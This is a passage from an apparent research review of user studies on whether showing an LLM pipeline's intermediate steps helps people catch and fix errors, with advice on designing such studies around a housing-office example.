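The idea that visible stages help people repair errors goes back to *AI Chains*. Wu and colleagues had 20 people do a writing task twice with the same language model, once through a chain of visible steps and once through a single text box, in counterbalanced order. Two judges who didn't know which version had produced which text preferred the chain's result in 85% and 80% of the pairs.

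With the chain, 77% of people's edits refined something the model had written, compared with 41% in the text box, where they more often deleted the output and tried again. Some people using the chain caught problems early. When making flashcards for a trip to Paris, they removed subjects such as education from the first step's list so that later steps wouldn't write sentences about them.

The study contained no planted errors, so it didn't measure how many errors people found or missed. No one used the chain with its steps hidden, so the better texts may have come from splitting the task rather than from people seeing the steps.

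One advantage of the chain over an ordinary log was that people could edit a step and rerun the later ones. One participant changed a heading from "types of interactions" to "places where conversation might occur" and saw the flashcards change to match. This small edit revealed more about the step's influence than reading the step could have. A housing office could likewise let its inspectors cross out a line and rerun the decider.

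The evidence for more recent tools is weaker. In *XAgen*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) had eight people repair faulty multi-agent workflows, once with a flowchart of the stages and once with raw logs and a commercial dashboard. People preferred the flowchart on all four ratings, and the order of the two setups was counterbalanced. But *XAgen* didn't measure whether people found the faults sooner or fixed them correctly, which the researchers plan to do in future. The flowchart also came with a model that judged each stage's output, and some participants copied its comments straight into their revised instructions, so they might also have copied a mistake about which stage was at fault.

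In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), 16 people used a tool that flags possible errors in a model's reasoning. They gave it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps, but they had no other tool or plain text to compare it with. In a separate technical test, an average of only about 31% of the steps it flagged were real errors.

People can even give higher ratings to a display they perform worse with. *Graphionale* (2026) compared reasons in ordinary text with the same kind of reasons in a graph. On verbal problems, participants who enjoy effortful thinking over-trusted the model less with the graph, but rated it less usable and less helpful than the text. Choosing a display by those ratings would have given them the one that led to more over-trust. On visual problems, the graph made people's trust less accurate.

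In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured whether people found errors in solutions to school mathematics problems. They randomly assigned each of 125 people to one of four displays of the same solutions. Each person reviewed ten solutions and had to identify the faulty step in any that were wrong.

| Display | Errors detected | Seconds per problem |
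|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 60 |
| Lines of simple code | 82.5% | 60 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 57.9 |

This is the clearest evidence here that the presentation of intermediate steps can help people find mistakes. It concerns only correctness, because the researchers used solutions with planted errors and didn't test what caused the model's answers. Nine in ten solutions in their pool were also wrong, and people who expect most solutions to be wrong will read more suspiciously than an official whose system is usually right.

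### Finding the stage to fix

The first wrong output in a pipeline's log isn't always the one to fix. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) separates "repair", where a stage corrects an earlier error, from "harm", where it makes a correct result wrong. If the damp pipeline's labeller removes an irrelevant line that the selector let through, the selector's mistake does no damage, but someone who reads the log from the top may still spend time improving the selector.

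Bu and colleagues attribute errors to a stage by giving the original problem back to that stage alone and measuring how much the final accuracy improves. People can use the log to guess which stage to try first, but they need to rerun the pipeline with this change to confirm the guess.

Early outputs are probably the best place to start looking for errors. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 false statements in the first stage of a four-stage pipeline for financial analysis. GPT-4o detected 72.0% of them in the first stage's output but only 50.9% in the last stage's. By then, a false number had gone into a calculation and the result had become a sentence in a polished report. When automatic checks ran between the stages, 16.2% of the false statements survived, compared with 58.4% when the same checks ran only at the end. The checkers were models, so the percentages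 may not hold for people. But a person would also find it easier to compare a single number with its source than to discover that a fluent conclusion rests on a false one.

### What a sound study needs

A study of whether a pipeline's intermediate outputs help people should start by choosing one of the four uses. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) similarly separates understanding how the steps fit together, finding errors, and trusting the answer to the right degree. Someone can do well on one of these and badly on another.

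The study then has to rule out practice effects, which the suicide-research pilot could not do. Testing each condition on a separate group avoids them, as in the fact-checking experiment. Counterbalancing the order of conditions also works, as long as people don't see the same cases twice.

A study of whether intermediate outputs help people needs cases where the system is wrong. If the system is always right, any display that makes people more trusting will appear to help. To detect an improvement from 50% to 60% in how often people catch a wrong decision, a study needs about 390 judgments of wrong decisions per group, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting it. It needs more if each person judges several, because one person's judgments tend to be similar. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, each group must make at least 3,900 judgments in total. Researchers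 can reduce this number by including extra wrong cases, but people may then become unusually suspicious. One compromise is to keep errors rare for some participants and check whether the displays rank in the same order for them.

The most neglected requirement is a fair comparison. For the damp pipeline, one group should receive only the surveyor's report, a second should also receive the decision, and a third should receive both plus the selected lines. Comparing the second and third groups shows what the lines add. The first group shows whether people would do just as well without the pipeline, which is quite possible with a six-line report. With a 60-page report, the lines could save a lot of time. Drawing on earlier work, *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* argues that explanations help only when people can verify the answer, and that people verify only when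 it takes little enough effort.

None of these groups would show whether faithfulness matters to people. To test that, the office could build two versions of the pipeline that give the same answers and select the same lines on a set of ordinary reports. The decider would base its decision on the selected lines in the first version and on the tenant's complaint in the second. Since the logs are identical, people should be equally good at checking the answers with either one. The researchers would then change the complaint or the stain in a new report and have people predict the decision. Those who had the second version's log would probably expect, wrongly, that the stain would affect the decision.
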